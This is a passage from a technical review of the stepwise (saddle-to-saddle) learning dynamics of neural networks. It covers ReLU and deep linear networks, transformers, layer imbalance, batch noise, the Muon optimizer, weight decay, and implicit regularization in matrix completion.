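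Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure is exact for diagonal linear networks in the limit where the starting weights go to zero. It produces the same saddles and jump times that Pesme and Flammarion had derived, under the same assumption that the inputs are in general position. There is no general proof that gradient flow follows the procedure in other networks.

The procedure used by Kunin and colleagues reproduces earlier results for fully connected linear networks, which learn singular modes, and for linear transformers made only of attention layers, which learn principal components of the data. They also applied it to networks with quadratic units that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Trained networks solve this task with waves of different frequencies, and the procedure predicts that they learn the waves in order from largest coefficient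 to smallest. Experiments matched the procedure's predictions across several architectures.

### A complete sequence for ReLU networks

ReLU networks are easier to analyze when all the training inputs are perpendicular to each other, because fitting one example then doesn't require changing a unit's response to any other. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved in 2022 that, with such inputs, gradient flow from small weights trains a network with one hidden layer to fit the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

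The proof assumes that the network has one unit with a positive outgoing weight that initially responds to every example with a positive target, and a second unit that does the same for negative targets. Training then has only two jumps, one for each sign. But with 32 positive examples, a random unit meets the first condition with probability 2⁻³³, so a network would need billions of units to have a good chance of containing such a unit.

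Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, removed this requirement and proved that training passes through the whole sequence of saddles in much narrower networks. They assume squared loss, gradient flow and inputs of length one. All units start with the same small total weight, balanced between incoming and outgoing weights. They also assume that once a unit's response to an example reaches zero, it stays at zero, as happens in practice.

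A unit can help fit an example only if it responds to that example at initialization and its outgoing weight has the same sign as the target. While the unit is dormant, its weights turn towards the examples it can fit that still have errors. It grows at a rate equal to the square root of the sum of those examples' squared targets, divided by the total number of examples. With time measured in units of ln(1/α), where α is the initial size of the weights, a unit activates when its accumulated growth reaches 1. It then fits all its remaining examples at once, and the other active units do not change.

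Take four examples with targets 3, 2, 2 and 1, and three units with positive outgoing weights.

| Unit | Examples it can fit | Initial growth rate | Accumulated growth at t = 1.11 | Growth rate after t = 1.11 | Activation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | – | 1.11 |
| B | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.25 | never |

Unit A activates first and fits examples 1 and 2, which lowers the loss from 2.25 to 0.625. C is then closer to activation than B, but it now has only example 4 left to fit, so it slows down and B overtakes it. When B activates, it fits examples 3 and 4, the loss falls to zero, and C stays dormant.

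ReLU networks thus combine features of the two mechanisms. The random initialization determines which examples a unit can fit, and the targets of those examples determine how fast it grows. Two units that can fit exactly the same examples should grow in the same direction and act as a single unit. For simplicity, the theorem assumes that no such pair exists.

Town and colleagues had to handle two difficulties in their proof that do not arise with only two jumps. Each unit's accumulated growth carries over from earlier saddles, as in diagonal networks. A newly activated unit may also respond to examples that other units have already fitted, as B does to example 2. They showed that the new unit does not significantly disturb the fit to those examples.

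In a test on a network with six units and 64 training examples, the loss dropped at the times the formula predicted. The number of units a network needs to fit every example is proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 64 examples and 30 units, the probability that some example has no suitable unit is at most about 1 percent.

The final solution usually doesn't have the smallest possible weights. In the four-example calculation, half the sum of squared weights is √13 + √5, or 5.84, while a single unit that fitted all four examples would need √18, or 4.24. Town and colleagues proved that for large data sets with bounded targets, the sum of squared weights is typically within a constant factor of the minimum. Their bound does not show how the sum changes with width. The analysis depends on perpendicular inputs. With other data, a ReLU network can align early with too few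 directions and stay stuck.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

For deeper ReLU networks trained on general data, the theorems cover much less of training. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how the weights leave the origin. Near the origin, the part of the loss that drives training scales with the D-th power of the weights in a network of depth D. The weights can grow along certain directions without turning, and each direction has its own growth speed. In a linear network, every layer is rank one along the fastest of these directions.

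They proved a weaker version for ReLU networks, in which later layers come closer to rank one than earlier ones. In layer ℓ, let the size of a weight matrix be the sum of its squared singular values. All singular values except the largest together contribute at most a fraction

8c/(√ℓ − c)

of this size, where c depends on the data and on the fastest escape speed. The bound also limits how much the ReLU function changes the values in that layer, so the later layers are nearly linear.

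The bound is informative only for very deep networks. If c is 1, it falls below 100 percent only after layer 81, and it is still 89 percent at layer 100. The direct evidence for networks of ordinary depth comes from a six-layer network trained on MNIST. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training.

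An early layer can have a rank above one even along the fastest escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle and gave them alternating targets of 1 and −1. For a network with three weight matrices, the fastest escape with rank one in every layer has a speed of 0.414, but they found another with rank two in the first layer and a speed of 0.5. In simulations that held the total size of the weights fixed, wider networks were more likely to reach this faster escape.

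They conjecture that training continues through further saddles and that a different measure, called bottleneck rank, rises at each one. The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest number of intermediate values through which a network could pass all the information needed to compute it. One obstacle to a proof is that the layers are only approximately rank one, and nobody has shown that they stay that way until the next saddle. Distinct plateaus may require depth as well as small starting weights. In their experiments, plateaus were clearer with six layers than with four.

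Kumar and Haupt studied training near later saddles at which some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. For a broad class of networks, including deep ReLU networks under some conditions, they proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, the network's weights stay nearby for a long time. During that time, the weights of those neurons remain small and settle into a fixed direction, as weights do near the origin. In simulations, the network then moved to another saddle of the same type, but they did not prove this step.

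Transformers and many other deep networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more layers. Zhang and colleagues compared four-layer networks with no skip connection, with a connection that skips one layer, and with a connection that skips two. All of them learned in stages, and those that skipped more layers learned faster. The weights in the skipped layers could stay near zero, so fewer layers had to escape from the origin. A network with skip connections can therefore spend much less time on a plateau than its number of layers would suggest.

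### Leap complexity and transformers

Networks can also learn in stages when a target depends on only a few of many inputs. In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz related these stages to the target's leap complexity, which measures how many new inputs a network has to learn at once. For inputs that are each 1 or −1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of one because each term adds only one new input, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of three. The rank of the weights in their two-layer networks rises in a sequence that depends on these leaps. They train the two layers separately in their analysis, and Town and colleagues note that the activation function and training algorithm are both nonstandard.

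Boix-Adserà, Abbe and three co-authors also obtained a result for transformers with softmax attention in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. Softmax attention weights always add up to one, so a head with zero key and query weights still outputs an average over all positions. Most of the constructions for linear attention therefore do not apply.

The paper makes the problem tractable by assuming that all the weight matrices in the attention heads are diagonal. The product of the key and query matrices is then also diagonal, and each diagonal entry is a product of two weights, like the coefficients of a diagonal linear network. The same holds for a head's value and output matrices, which determine what information it passes on. In the limit where the scale α of the initial weights goes to zero, training alternates between plateaus of length proportional to ln(1/α) and rapid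 changes. Each stage raises the rank of at most one of these products, in one head, by at most one.

With softmax, a head initially averages all positions, so its value and output weights can begin to grow on their own. Its key and query weights have almost no gradient until the head produces some output. In linear attention, the value, key and query weights must grow together, so the wait is proportional to 1/α.

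The theorem allows any number of layers and heads, but it requires that only the attention weights are trained and that all nonlinear functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that no two entries activate at the same moment, that each stage ends at a strict local minimum for the active entries, and that small disturbances do not change where a stage ends. The authors checked the last two assumptions numerically in a model with one attention head. The theorem does not cover the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for language models, because the weights may grow forever instead of settling at each stage.

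In their 2023 experiments, they dropped most of these restrictions. They trained image transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They used full weight matrices and cross-entropy loss, and trained all the layers with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Since ordinary starting weights already have high rank, they measured the rank of the change in the weights since the start of training. This rank rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. In an image transformer trained on CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights led to lower final ranks and made the stepwise growth easier to see.

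These measurements support the prediction that attention layers add directions over time. They are weaker evidence that training passes near a sequence of saddles, because the rank of the change would also rise gradually if a network learned many directions over widely overlapping periods without ever approaching a saddle.

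## Starting weights, data and optimizers that blur the stages, 2022–2026

Small, balanced starting weights delay the learning of each mode because they place the network close to the saddle at the origin. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance c = a² − b² between a mode's weights in the first and second layers, so if these weights start out unequal in size, they always stay at least √|c| from the saddle.

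For aligned weights, Saxe and colleagues' equation for unequal layers is

τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u).

If |c| is much larger than 2s, the term 4u² stays negligible throughout training, so the equation becomes τ du/dt = |c|(s − u). Starting from u = 0, its solution is

u(t) = s(1 − e^(−|c|t/τ)).

This is a single layer's exponential curve, sped up by a factor of |c|. The next table gives half-learning times from the full equation for modes that start at u = 0 with τ = 1.

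| Imbalance c | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

The order is the same in every row, but at c = 10 the weakest mode takes only 3 percent longer than the strongest.

### Exact solutions from sigmoidal to exponential learning

Fukumizu's 1998 formula, and an extension that Braun and colleagues published in 2022, required balanced layers. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the same matrix equation for layers with an equal imbalance c along every hidden direction. Their solution doesn't require the weights to be aligned with the data, but it does require whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

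In this solution, a mode of strength s evolves through exponentials with rate √(s² + c²/4)/τ. At c = 0, the rates are proportional to the strengths, so the modes have separate timescales. At c = 10, the rates for strengths 4 and 1 are 6.4/τ and 5.1/τ. As c grows, all the rates approach |c|/(2τ), so they stop depending on strength, even for unaligned starting weights.

The imbalance also affects which layer learns the structure of the task. In a balanced network, modes of strength 4 and 1 end with squared weights of 4 and 1 in both layers. With |c| = 10, the squared weights end at 11.4 and 10.1 in the larger layer and at 1.40 and 0.099 in the smaller one. The ratio between the two modes, which is 4 in the balanced network, is therefore about 1.1 in the larger layer and 14 in the smaller one. Because the larger layer dominates the tangent kernel, training is lazy by the usual measure, even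 though the smaller layer has learned features of the data.

Those features can still be useful. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a table of living things and their properties, then taught them a new property of one item by changing only the weights to that property's output. The networks extended the property to related items when the first layer was the smaller one, but not when it was much larger.

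Imbalance also helps a network that has to unlearn a task. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode of strength s and the target changes to −s. The two weights are equal, so they shrink together to the saddle at zero. In simulations, rounding errors move the weights off the saddle, but only after a very long delay. With unequal layers, the weights avoid the saddle and the network learns the reversed task.

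Training can start lazy and become rich later when a network's layers have unequal weights. If the network has more inputs than hidden units and its first layer has much larger weights than its second, early training changes mainly the second layer. The first layer passes on only some of the input directions. If these don't include all the ones the task needs, the network first fits the part of the task that the available directions allow, then enters a rich phase in which the first layer rotates. Dominé and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime, and the delay grows with the imbalance between the layers.

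Nonlinear units can reverse the effect. A 2024 study by Kunin and colleagues, cited by Dominé and colleagues, found that a nonlinear network learns features rapidly when its second layer starts larger than its first. Small changes in the first layer then alter which inputs each unit responds to, and so change the kernel. The linear formula therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an unbalanced nonlinear network will be lazy.

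### Starting size in ordinary training

A separate experiment suggests the scale of the starting weights matters most when training resembles gradient flow. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained nine-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 and varied this scale 25-fold. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fitted over 99.5 percent of the training images at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 percent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 percent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

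With Adam and Muon, the gap was only about 4 percentage points, and it disappeared under a standard SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images. Das and colleagues conclude that large steps, noise and weight decay gradually erase the influence of the size of the starting weights. Their networks used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs, so larger starting weights mainly made each step relatively smaller. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about saddles, but it shows that a theory based on small steps can overstate how long the starting size matters.

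In 2025, Bordelon and Pehlevan studied deep linear networks that start from random weights. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, they used dynamical mean-field theory to calculate the error on new data when depth, width and the amount of data are all large and in fixed proportions. Their equations predict how much extra width helps. For some structured data, they also predict a loss that falls as a power of training time, with no visible steps.

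### Smooth loss curves made of many steps

The aligned theory can produce a power law too. Suppose the inputs are whitened and mode k has strength k^(−β), with β above ½. Every mode starts at the same small amplitude u₀. Mode k reaches half its final amplitude at about t = Kk^β, where K is (τ/2) ln(1/u₀), if we ignore the slow change of the logarithm with k. By time t, the network has therefore learned about n = (t/K)^(1/β) modes. The remaining loss is

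½ Σ k^(−2β) ≈ n^(1−2β)/(2(2β − 1)),

where the sum runs over all modes after the n-th. Substituting for n gives a loss proportional to t^(−(2−1/β)). For β = 1, doubling the training time halves the loss.

The steps are hard to see because each removes a smaller share of the remaining loss than the last, and because the transitions overlap. For β = 1, learning the tenth mode removes about a tenth of the remaining loss, and learning the hundredth removes about 1 percent. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1, the tenth mode takes 22 time units to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its final amplitude, while the eleventh reaches its halfway point only 5 units after the tenth. Each mode still waits a long time and then follows its own S-shaped curve. Martin and colleagues' calculation with a continuous range of strengths gave a smooth curve for the same reason.

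Nam and colleagues derived a similar law for their model of parity tasks, in which task frequency replaces mode strength. They made the frequency of task k proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Frequency determines both how fast the network learns a task and how much the task counts in the loss. After training time T, the number of learned tasks n is proportional to T^(1/(α+1)). The tasks that remain contribute a loss proportional to n^(−α), so

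L ∝ T^(−α/(α+1)).

They proved this law, including its constant factor, for models and data sets large enough not to limit learning. With α = 0.6, the exponent is −0.375, so training ten times as long cuts the loss by 58 percent. If the model can learn only N tasks, the loss levels off at a value proportional to N^(−α). When a compute budget C is divided optimally between model size and training time, the loss is proportional to C^(−α/(α+2)).

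However, the total loss can follow a power law even without stages. If a single weight replaces each product of two weights in this model, every task's error shrinks exponentially from the start, with no plateau, at a rate proportional to the task's frequency. The total loss still falls with the exponent −α/(α+1), because rare tasks remain slow to learn. The exponent alone can't distinguish the two models, so researchers have to measure the tasks separately. Nam and colleagues did this for a transformer as well as their network with one hidden layer, and again found S-shaped curves at about the predicted times.

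With whitened inputs, however, a single layer learns every mode at the same rate and its loss falls exponentially, so the power law in the first calculation comes entirely from how two layers separate the modes. How much we can infer about stages from a smooth loss curve therefore depends on what else we know about the data.

### Noise from small batches

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* models training as gradient flow plus random noise, which represents the error from estimating each gradient on a small batch. The variance of this noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size and also depends on the current weights. If the weights stay aligned and balanced, each mode follows its own stochastic differential equation.

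Because the noise depends on the weights, it changes as the network learns a mode. For a single training example, the gradient for a mode's weight in one layer is proportional to the remaining error s − u and to the weight in the other layer. At D = 2, the noise in the amplitude is therefore proportional to u(s − u). It is close to zero before the mode starts to grow, largest at u = s/2, and zero again once the network has learned the mode. For depth D, the product becomes u^(2−2/D)(s − u), which peaks at 60 percent of the final amplitude when D = 4.

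Simulations of a linear network with four weight matrices matched the predicted rise and fall of the noise, and the time of maximum noise was a good predictor of when each mode was learned. The main features also appeared without aligned or balanced starting weights. A common simpler model, which gives the noise the same strength at every point and in every direction, described the experiments less accurately.

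In a network with six weight matrices and five modes, SGD learned the modes in the same order as full-batch gradient descent but took longer to learn each one.

Random variation between batches is one source of delay, as a calculation for a single balanced mode at D = 2 shows. While u is small, each step multiplies both weights by 1 + ηsm, where η is the learning rate and m is the batch average of the squared input along the mode. The average of m is 1, but its variation lowers the typical growth rate. For Gaussian inputs, growth slows by a fraction of about ηs/b, where b is the batch size. With η = 0.01, s = 4 and one example per step, this is about 4 percent. The calculation leaves out noise that mixes the modes, which may cause further delay.

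If the targets contain random errors, some noise remains after the network has learned every mode. This noise can slowly push the network toward some solutions over others, but without it the network settles at the same solution as gradient flow.

### Muon and the reversed order

SGD still moves the weights, on average, in proportion to the gradient, but the optimizer Muon does not. *To Use or not to Use Muon* lists the language model DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with Muon. For each weight matrix, Muon combines the current gradient with earlier ones and writes the result as a singular value decomposition USVᵀ. It then replaces every nonzero singular value with 1 by taking a step in the direction UVᵀ. The weights therefore move as far along a direction with a gradient of 0.001 as along one with a gradient of 10.

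In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation instead of an exact decomposition. Most of the theory concerns spectral gradient descent, which computes the decomposition exactly and uses only the current gradient.

For aligned, balanced weights at D = 2, each layer has one weight a = √u per mode, and its gradient is a(u − s). The spectral rule keeps only the sign, which gives da/dt = sign(s − u). Since u = a²,

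du/dt = 2√u sign(s − u).

Jacobs and Burkholz absorb the factor of 2 into the unit of time and write

du/dt = √u sign(s − u).

In these units √u rises at a constant rate of ½ until it reaches √s, so a mode that starts very small is fully learned at t = 2√s. For strengths 4, 2 and 1, all three amplitudes are 1 at t = 2, when the weakest mode stops growing. The other two reach 2 at t = 2.83, and the strongest reaches 4 at t = 4. The loss falls from 10.5 to 5, then 2, then 0 at these times, without a plateau. Smaller starting weights cannot create a plateau, because reducing u₀ from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ adds only about 0.2 to each learning time.

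The intermediate solutions also differ. Gradient flow passes close to the best fits of rank one, two and so on, whereas in spectral descent all modes grow from the start, with equal amplitudes until the weaker ones are fully fitted. Stopping spectral descent early therefore does not filter out weak modes. In the models that Lampinen and Ganguli studied, the weakest modes in the data are mostly noise, and spectral descent would finish fitting these first.

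In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) found the same growth from small random weights. The layers first align with each other and with the target, and they align earlier when the starting weights are smaller. After alignment, Muon conserves a − b instead of a² − b² for the two weights a and b of each mode, so they follow a straight line rather than a hyperbola. They support these claims with calculations and simulations but not rigorous proofs.

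A fixed step size also prevents Muon from settling. Near the solution, each weight overshoots by up to one step, reverses direction and overshoots again. Halving the learning rate at every step removes the oscillation once the weights are close enough. The weights can also jump back and forth across the origin for a long time if they start out badly misaligned and small compared with the steps.

The weakest mode finishes first in only some models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses linear attention trained to infer a linear rule from a list of examples, where gradient flow learns one head at a time. Under spectral descent from aligned weights, all the heads grow together, and when the lists are long, a head that handles an input direction of variance λ finishes in a time proportional to λ^(−1/3). The finishing time is determined by how far the weights have to grow, so directions with larger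 variance finish first because they need smaller weights.

### Rare classes and misleading features

Equal growth can help when an important pattern is weak in the data. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) studied a linear model in which each class of examples corresponds to a mode, and rarer classes have weaker modes. They proved that if there are enough classes and the rarest is rare enough, spectral descent has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient flow while spectral descent is still learning that class. The advantage grows at least in proportion to time over this period. Both methods reach the same final solution, so the theorem describes a benefit of stopping early.

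Depth brings the finishing times even closer together. With D weight matrices and very small starting weights, spectral descent learns a mode in a time proportional to the D-th root of the mode's final amplitude. In one example, three classes make up 55, 30 and 15 percent of the data. With one weight matrix, the mode for the most common class takes 49 percent longer to learn than the mode for the rarest. The difference falls to 22 percent with two matrices and 11 percent with four.

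Vasudeva and colleagues also tested spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one set of handwritten digits, each digit appeared in its usual colour 99 percent of the time. The strongest components of the images represented colour, and weaker ones represented the digit's shape. Muon learned to recognize digits in unusual colours much sooner than a version of gradient descent with fixed-length steps.

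Muon also did better than SGD on the worst-performing group of examples in three other data sets: images combining digits with photographs, pairs of sentences, and celebrity faces. Its advantage over Adam was less consistent. Adam did slightly better on the sentence pairs and about as well on the faces after longer training. Small language models trained on children's stories learned both rare and frequent tokens faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam.

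*To Use or not to Use Muon* reports an experiment whose result depends on the strength of a spurious feature. Each training image showed a handwritten digit plus one extra pixel, whose position also identified the digit. A convolutional network could therefore learn the shape, the pixel or both. Some test images had no extra pixel, and others had one that indicated the wrong digit.

When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. This agrees with the linear theory if brightness acts like mode strength. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps when that feature is the digit's shape and hurts when it is the pixel, while Muon learns both from the start. The two sets of experiments are therefore consistent, since colour was the stronger feature in the coloured digits.

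Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding structure that several tasks share. In another experiment from the same paper, a linear network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, connected through one hidden layer. Each source used its own code for the same four numbers. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source–destination pairs. With SGD, the network also gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairs. With spectral descent, it learned the training pairs perfectly but did not give correct outputs for the rest. A pathway that serves many pairs receives a larger gradient and grows faster under SGD, and spectral descent removes this advantage.

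A small transformer showed a similar difference. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it also handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, but it did not when trained with Muon. The SGD-trained model also failed to generalize when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization, or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have. They say their small experiments do not settle how Muon affects large models.

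### Small batches bring back the order

Jacobs and Burkholz argue that the parallel growth in these theories comes from using the full data set at every step. Suppose the true gradient in one direction is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The sign of the noisy gradient is then almost random and averages 0.08. If the true gradient is 2, the average is 0.16. Noise therefore makes the average step nearly proportional to the gradient again.

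They assume aligned, balanced weights and Gaussian noise whose variance is σ² times the current loss L. The average growth of a mode is then

du/dt = √u erf((s − u)/√(2σ²L)),

where erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped version of the sign. For large σ, it is nearly a straight line. After a change in the unit of time that is the same for all modes, the equation becomes

du/dt = √u (s − u).

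Its solution is u(t) = s tanh²(√s t/2) when u starts very small. The table compares the times at which modes grow from 10 to 90 percent of their final amplitude under three rules, all with D = 2 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The unit of time differs between rows, so only times in the same row are comparable.

| Training rule | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.63–2.17 | 3.08–4.18 | 5.81–8.01 |
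| Spectral descent, full batch | 1.26–3.79 | 0.89–2.68 | 0.63–1.90 |
| Spectral descent, strong noise | 0.33–1.82 | 0.46–2.57 | 0.65–3.63 |

Noise restores the order from strongest to weakest, but in this formula it does not restore timescale separation. The three windows in the last row overlap, and smaller starting weights would not separate them, because √u initially grows at a rate of s/2 even from zero. At greater depth, u^(1−1/D) replaces √u in the equation, which strengthens the separation. The equation becomes logistic only in the limit of infinite depth, where waiting times grow without bound as the starting weights shrink.

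The separation was clearer in simulations than the formula predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer linear network on a 10 × 10 target of rank 5, with starting weights of about 10⁻⁷. With full-batch spectral descent, the network learned the five modes in parallel, but with one example per step it learned them one after another, with pronounced delays. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that the formula does not predict these delays because it treats the noise as equal in all directions, whereas small-batch noise is concentrated in a few.

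The averaging argument works even for non-Gaussian symmetric noise with infinite variance, because taking the sign limits the size of every step. In a diagonal network of depth 20 with 100 inputs and 40 examples, full-batch sign descent fitted the data with many nonzero coefficients. With small batches or added noise, sign descent recovered the correct solution, which had only five nonzero coefficients.

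Jacobs and Burkholz then trained larger models with Muon and measured the effective rank of their weights. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate tested. The effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices rose by about 42 percent from the smallest batch to the largest.

The effect was much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6 percent at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3 percent when the learning rate increased in proportion. The number of training tokens was fixed, so the largest batch also allowed only a quarter as many steps, which could itself affect the rank. A lower final rank is consistent with sequential learning but does not show the order in which the model learned.

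Jacobs and Burkholz leave realistic batch noise and nonlinear architectures to future work. It is also unclear how small a batch has to be. The pixel experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* used batches of only 64 images, and Muon still learned both features together.

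## Whether the first solution reached is the last, 2017–2026

Knowing which part of a task a network learns first is not enough to determine where training ends or whether the network keeps everything it learned along the way. In the aligned theory with whitened inputs, the network learns the strongest mode first, keeps everything it learns, and ends at the best fit. These questions are harder to answer when parts of the task overlap, when many solutions fit the data, or when training includes weight decay or noise.

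### Why a single mode is never lost

With one hidden layer, a mode's amplitude u follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). The right-hand side is positive for u between 0 and s, so an amplitude that starts small rises towards s without ever decreasing. The false prediction that a salmon can fly appears during training and later disappears, but only because a later mode cancels it, while the animal–plant mode that caused the error stays at full strength.

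Weight decay seems a natural way to make a network forget. It adds the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss of a two-weight mode, so the equations become

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) − λa and τ db/dt = a(s − ab) − λb.

For balanced weights, the product rule gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u − λ).

This is the earlier equation with s replaced by s − λ. A mode with s below λ shrinks from the start, so the network never learns it. A stronger mode rises to s − λ and stays there. The table gives half-learning times for u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1.

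| Weight decay λ | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 6.91 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 4.74 | 13.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.95 | 13.1 | never |

Weight decay therefore stretches the gaps between modes and keeps the weakest from ever growing. This can keep out noise, but it also shrinks useful modes. In Lampinen and Ganguli's example with a true mode of strength 3, λ = 2 is just enough to exclude the whole noise band, and it cuts the useful mode from 3.33 to 1.33. The resulting error is 0.41, compared with 0.21 at the best amplitude.

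In deeper networks, weight decay can stop learning altogether. The equation for depth D is

τ du/dt = Du(u^(1−2/D)(s − u) − λ).

For D above 2, the bracket is negative when u is small enough, no matter how strong the mode is. If each of three layers starts at 0.01, the network learns a mode of strength 4 only when λ is below about 0.04. The origin changes from a saddle that training leaves slowly to a local minimum that it doesn't leave.

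None of these equations can describe a mode that rises and later falls. Each makes the rate of change depend only on the current amplitude, so the amplitude cannot rise through a value and later fall through it. A network can lose something it has learned only if the modes interact, the dynamics depend on another property of the weights, such as the imbalance between layers, or the target or penalty changes during training.

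### The dispute over the end point

The order of learning can affect where a successful run ends only if more than one matrix fits the data. For that case, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent started near zero finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They trained the product UUᵀ on measurements of unknown symmetric 50 × 50 matrices, each with 1,275 free entries. In one experiment, this method recovered a rank-2 matrix well from 300 measurements, even though U was wide enough for the product to have any rank. Its solutions had nearly the smallest nuclear norm of any that fit the measurements, even when there were only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix.

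"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" (2017) conjectured that with small enough steps and starting weights, gradient descent always ends at the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The paper proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that any two give the same product in either order. Such matrices share one set of perpendicular directions, so the problem reduces to a diagonal network with one non-negative coefficient per direction, and the nuclear norm becomes the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. If the matrices do not commute, the order in which training applies its corrections matters, and the proof no longer applies.

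The counterexample by Li and colleagues is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, where R is any number above 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | ? | 1 | R |
| Row 2 | ? | ? | R | ? |
| Row 3 | 1 | R | ? | ? |
| Row 4 | R | ? | ? | ? |

One completion of the matrix is the outer product of the vector (1, R, 1, R) with itself, which has rank one and nuclear norm 2R² + 2. Another has R on the diagonal and 1 in the other empty cells. It has rank two but a nuclear norm of only 4R, the smallest possible. With R = 100, the two norms are 20,002 and 400.

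Gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights ends at the first matrix. A single component grows first, as in the greedy algorithm that Li and colleagues derived. By symmetry, this component has the form (a, b, a, b), and it fits every known entry when a = 1 and b = R. The error is then zero, so no second component grows and training stops at rank one, regardless of norm.

The result holds in the limit of vanishing weights, which is hard to approach when R = 100. The two fastest directions at the origin then grow at rates of 100.5 and 99.5. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the part of the weights left outside the strongest direction, and reducing that part to a tenth would require starting weights of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With R = 2 the rates are 2.56 and 1.56, and starting weights of about 0.003 are enough. The norms are then 10 and 8, so the example still refutes the conjecture, at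 a starting size that people could use.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a more extreme outcome in a smaller problem, completing a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in both off-diagonal positions, 0 at the bottom right, and an unknown entry x at the top left. Every completion has rank two, but the matrix approaches rank one as x grows.

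| Unknown entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The proof uses the determinant, which is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Every exact completion has determinant −1. Under gradient flow from balanced weights, the singular values of the product matrix never reach zero, so its determinant cannot change sign. With common random initializations, the determinant starts positive with probability one half. In that case, the product of the diagonal entries must always exceed the product of the other two. As training fits the known entries, the product of the other two approaches 1 while the bottom right entry approaches 0, so the unknown entry, x, must grow without limit. By the time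 each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, x is at least 98.

As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity while its effective rank falls to one. The theorem covers every depth of two or more. The proof that the loss goes to zero covers only D = 2 and a start at a multiple of the identity, though Razin and Cohen also saw this happen in simulations at other depths. The norms diverge because the known bottom right entry is zero. If it were 0.1, x would only need to reach 10 for the matrix to have rank exactly one.

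Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent favours low rank, and their experiments with tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions) support this. Their theorem and the 4 × 4 example are strong evidence against any account based on norms for full matrices, but they don't prove that training always finds the lowest rank. The greedy description is of the path training takes, and it determines the end point only through the order in which components start to grow.

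### One kind of input learned first

A network that receives sound and images may learn to use one and ignore the other for a long time. Suppose each kind of input passes through its own two-layer linear branch, and the network adds the two results. For one sound feature with variance 4 and one image feature with variance 1, let the target be 0.5 times the sound plus 1.5 times the image. If the two are uncorrelated, each branch follows

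τ du/dt = 2u(s − d·u),

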